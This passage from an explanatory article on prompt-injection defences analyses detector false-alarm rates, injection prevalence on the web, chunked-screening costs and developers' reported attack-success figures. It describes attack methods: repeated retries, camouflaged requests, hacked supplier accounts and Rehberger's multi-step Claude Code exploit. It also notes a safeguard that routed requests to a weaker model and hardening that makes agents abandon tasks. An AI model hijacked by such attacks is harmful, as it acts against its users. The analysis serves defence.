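| 1 in 100,000 | 1 of 1, most likely | 2,000 | 0.05% |

If a company receives 10,000 outside messages a day and one in 1,000 is an attack, it would get about 210 alarms, ten of them real. Checking them at two minutes each would take someone seven hours a day.

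Catching every attack would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 4.7% to 4.8%, whereas reducing the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to about half. To be reasonably confident of a rate that low, an operator would need to test about 3,000 harmless messages and get no false alarms.

### How common are injections?

The best public count comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, which reports the earlier figure of about 12,000 injections in 1.2 billion web addresses. The addresses came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The injections were on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000, and those pages belonged to only 285 hosts.

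Few of them resemble the invoice message. Site operators placed 81% of the injections on their own sites, and many of the most common ones were instructions for AI systems to return random numbers or stop with an error. Visitors left only 220, in places such as forum comments. Google also searched Common Crawl and, according to SecurityWeek, found pranks, attempts to deter AI agents and search engine manipulation, along with some malicious attacks.

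The true number is probably higher. The first study searched for 3,963 known phrases. Its researchers call the result a lower bound because the method can miss disguised or non-English injections, as trackr.live's *Half the Validated Prompt Injections Rode in HTTP Headers* (2026) points out. The method would also miss a camouflaged request for invoices.

Even this search for explicit phrases produced mostly false alarms. Of 27,860 matches in Common Crawl, 12,075 (43%) were counted as real injections, and the rest were in harmless places such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. The researchers counted every match in a server's technical headers as real. Without those matches, the share of real injections falls to about 30%.

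Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for company email. The rate could be much higher there than on the web, because an attacker has more reason to write to a particular company than to plant text on a random page. An operator can estimate the rate by having people check a random sample of messages, including ones the detector passed. If one message in 1,000 is an attack, the sample would need thousands of messages to include more than a few attacks.

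### Processing time

Shavit reports that RLM-JB took up to three times as long as the baseline. The comparison is loose because RLM-JB ran on GPT-5, while the baseline was GPT-5.2 alone. If most of the test prompts were as short as the one Silverfort printed, the result is also weak evidence about long threads, where the number of chunks matters most.

The 400,000-character thread from the earlier example makes 334 chunks. If each worker call takes two seconds, one worker would need about 11 minutes, seven workers about a minute and a half, and 50 workers about 14 seconds. Running more workers in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the number of calls.

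The wait matters less if the company screens messages when they arrive, before anyone asks the assistant about them. The software can also store the verdict and reuse it each time the agent opens the thread. RLM-JB loses no information by screening before the user sets a task, because its workers never receive the task. Web pages are harder to screen in advance, since the agent usually fetches them during a task, while the user waits.

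### What one long document costs

Anthropic's strongest generally available model, Claude Fable 5.2, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The estimates below assume that the thread has 100,000 tokens, each check needs 500 tokens of instructions, and each verdict takes 100 tokens. In the last row, the root model also reads 1,000 tokens and writes 300 tokens of code for every chunk, as in one of the two versions in Shavit's appendix.

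| Method | Model calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole thread at once | 1 | 100,500 | 100 | $0.81 |
| 512-word blocks, fixed code | 127 | 163,500 | 12,700 | $1.82 |
| 1,200-character chunks, fixed code | 334 | 267,200 | 33,400 | $3.47 |
| 1,200-character chunks, new code for each | 668 | 601,200 | 133,600 | $10.15 |

Splitting the input into chunks with fixed code costs about four times as much as screening it in a single reading, mainly because every worker has to read the instructions and write its own verdict. Having the root model write new code for each chunk would nearly triple that cost, with no obvious benefit to detection. Larger chunks are cheaper and, in Chen and colleagues' tests, caused fewer false alarms. Reasoning before each verdict would add to all of these costs, since providers generally charge for reasoning as output.

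Under the same assumptions, a short email costs about one cent to check, so screening 10,000 a day would cost a little over $100. Many companies could afford that, and they don't need the strongest model for every call. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Claude Haiku 5.5 as a model for quick, repetitive work. The model's improved resistance to injections is useful in a worker, which has to read the attacker's text without obeying it.

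### Choosing what gets the full analysis

To save time, Shavit suggests running a lightweight detector first and reserving RLM-JB for high-risk inputs. This is supposed to preserve recall, but an attack that the first detector misses never reaches the second:

total recall = filter's recall × recall of the full analysis on what the filter passes on

If the filter catches 60% of attacks and the full analysis catches 98% of those, total recall is 58.8%. Even a perfect full analysis couldn't raise it above 60%. A filter this weak is plausible, since GPT-5.2 on its own caught between 53% and 60% of the attacks in the RLM-JB tests.

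The operator could loosen the filter, or choose inputs for full analysis by their length and source instead. The table compares these options at one attack per 1,000 inputs. The filters' error rates and the shares of long or unfamiliar inputs are invented. The full analysis has 98% recall and a 2% false positive rate in every case.

| What gets the full analysis | Harmless inputs analysed | Total recall | Alarms that are real |
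|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 98% | 5% |
| What a strict filter flags (60% of attacks) | 5% | 59% | 37% |
| What a loose filter flags (99% of attacks) | 30% | 97% | 14% |
| Anything long or from an unknown source (95% of attacks) | 20% | 93% | 19% |

The strict filter's alarms are far more likely to be correct, but it misses two attacks in five. Google's scan used a similar sequence, first searching for known patterns and then using Gemini and human reviewers to remove false positives. That works well for research into what attackers are doing, where missing some injections is acceptable, but an agent's defence needs to miss far fewer.

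The last two columns probably make the filters look better than they are. If the filter flags a harmless message, the full analysis is more likely than average to flag it too, so a larger share of the alarms would be false.

If inputs are selected for full analysis by length and source, an attacker can't avoid it by changing his wording. He could write a short message, but dilution is then less of a problem, so a single-pass check has a better chance of catching the attack. He could also use a known supplier's hacked account or get a colleague to forward his text. The rule should therefore depend on who wrote each passage, and treat forwarded text and attachments as unknown unless the company can establish where they came from. Inputs that aren't selected should still get a single-pass check.

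This rule also lets strangers increase the company's screening costs. A thousand book-length attachments at $3.47 each would cost about $3,500, so the company needs a spending limit. When the software reaches the limit, it should hold the remaining messages instead of letting them through unchecked.

OpenAI monitors all tool-using work by GPT-6 Astra in external deployment, at what it calls "significant compute cost". The monitoring is meant to catch misbehaviour by the model itself, not injections, but it shows that a large company considers full coverage affordable for at least one kind of check.

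### What to do after an alarm

When 19 out of 20 alarms are false, the operator's response mostly affects harmless messages. The main options have different costs:

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | What a real attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Block the whole input | The agent can't finish the task | Stop the user's work by setting off the alarm |
| Remove the flagged passage | The agent may lose a fact it needs | Use any part of the instruction left behind |
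| Ask the user | An interruption | Succeed if the user approves |
| Continue without risky tools | The agent can't send, pay or delete anything | Put a false statement in the answer |

Blocking is the simplest response, but it lets an outsider disrupt the company's work. Anyone who can add a message to the supplier thread could include an obvious injection and stop the assistant from filing the invoices. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that the usual ways of hardening an agent can also train it to give up as soon as something it reads seems suspicious, so the user's task fails along with the attack.

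Removing a passage lets the agent continue working if the detector can locate the whole instruction. Asking the user works only if alarms are rare and the question is easy to answer. Someone who has seen 19 false alarms will probably approve the next request without reading it. People are also better at judging actions than text, so the assistant should ask whether to send four invoices to a particular address rather than whether a message contains a prompt injection.

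For the office assistant, continuing without risky tools is probably the best first response. It can finish the task without sending email, because it only needs to read the thread, save files and write a summary. The summary should mention the alarm and identify the flagged message, because the outsider could still have gotten false information into the summary. If the user had asked the assistant to send the invoices somewhere, it would need to ask for approval.

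Another option is to train the agent to check, before each action, whether it serves the user's request. Zorz describes one such system, PIPETTE. After this training, a small model completed 65% of clean AgentDojo tasks, up from 62%, so it hadn't become too cautious. Attackers who could revise their text about 250 times still succeeded in up to 10% of 40 cases, which the researchers had chosen because simple attacks had worked on them before.

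### What developers report

Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 has some of the most detailed published figures for a deployed agent. Anthropic guards against injections with "probes" that inspect tool results before the model acts on them and a separate classifier that can block dangerous tool calls. A setting called auto mode combines the two.

The table shows how much they helped. The tests on coding and computer use added only the probes, while the browser test used auto mode:

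| Test | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded, without safeguards | Attempts that succeeded, with safeguards | Scenarios with a success, without | Scenarios with a success, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
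| Browser | 10 | 2.64% | 0% | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

Against the stronger coding attacker, the probes stopped more than three-quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but the attacker still got through at least once in 36 of 40 scenarios. The probes would therefore help a lot against someone who sends one email, but much less against someone who can try 200 times unnoticed. Anthropic calls this test highly permissive because the attacker had trained on the same 40 scenarios.

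The browser result is encouraging but comes from an easier test. Red-teamers developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and had only ten attempts per scenario. The injection results also don't include false positive rates for the probes or auto mode, so they don't show how many alarms would be real in normal use.

In the coding tests, one safeguard made the agent easier to hijack. When a separate classifier, meant to prevent misuse for hacking, flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead of Fable 5.1. This happened to about 64% of requests in the stronger test. All the successful attacks came through Opus 4.8, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. Developers therefore need to test their safeguards together.

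Earlier figures show that attackers succeed more often when they can try repeatedly. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 controlled a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

The quality of the safeguards also matters. In Anthropic's tests of its browser extension with Claude Opus 4.5, the original safeguards reduced attack success only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while improved ones reduced it to 1.4%. The attacker had 100 attempts per environment. In a later browser test, the newer Opus 4.8 had an attack success rate of 31.5% without safeguards, according to VentureBeat. That test used professional red-teamers and different environments, so the higher rate doesn't show that the newer model was worse.

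TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports OpenAI figures in which GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, while indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on average. The indirect rate is about 75 times higher, and it is the more relevant one for choosing a model to read email.

A large number of test attacks can also be misleading if many are alike. In the research Zorz describes, one automated tool found 7,132 successful attacks and another found 4,282. The model trained on the larger set did worse against new attacks. In its worst result, attacks hijacked 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other model. The researchers suspect that the tools kept rewording the same few tricks.

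Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge in which 6,000 injection attempts failed. He considers newer models much harder to attack, but still advises against deploying an agent where an injection could cause irreversible damage, because a more skilled attacker might succeed.

### A detector that scored zero

An agent that resists every attack in a test can still fail against a new one. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a case from August 2026 involving Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose default had just changed from asking the user to approve actions to auto mode. An outside firm hired by Anthropic tested auto mode with 72 attack scenarios, running each ten times, and none of the 720 runs succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed his own attack, which worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample.

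The user in Rehberger's test had only asked for a summary of a web page. Rehberger arranged the site so that a series of reasonable steps by the agent ended with it running his code, though the page didn't tell it to do anything harmful. Along the way, the agent refused to run an unknown program.

The two results are compatible because the 720 runs covered 72 scenarios, and Rehberger's attack was of a different kind. If the runs had been independent samples of all possible attacks, a success rate above about 0.4% would have been unlikely. A detector that searches text for malicious instructions would have had little to find in Rehberger's attack, and cutting the page into chunks wouldn't have helped. Running the agent's code in a well-isolated sandbox would have limited the damage even though the detector missed the attack.
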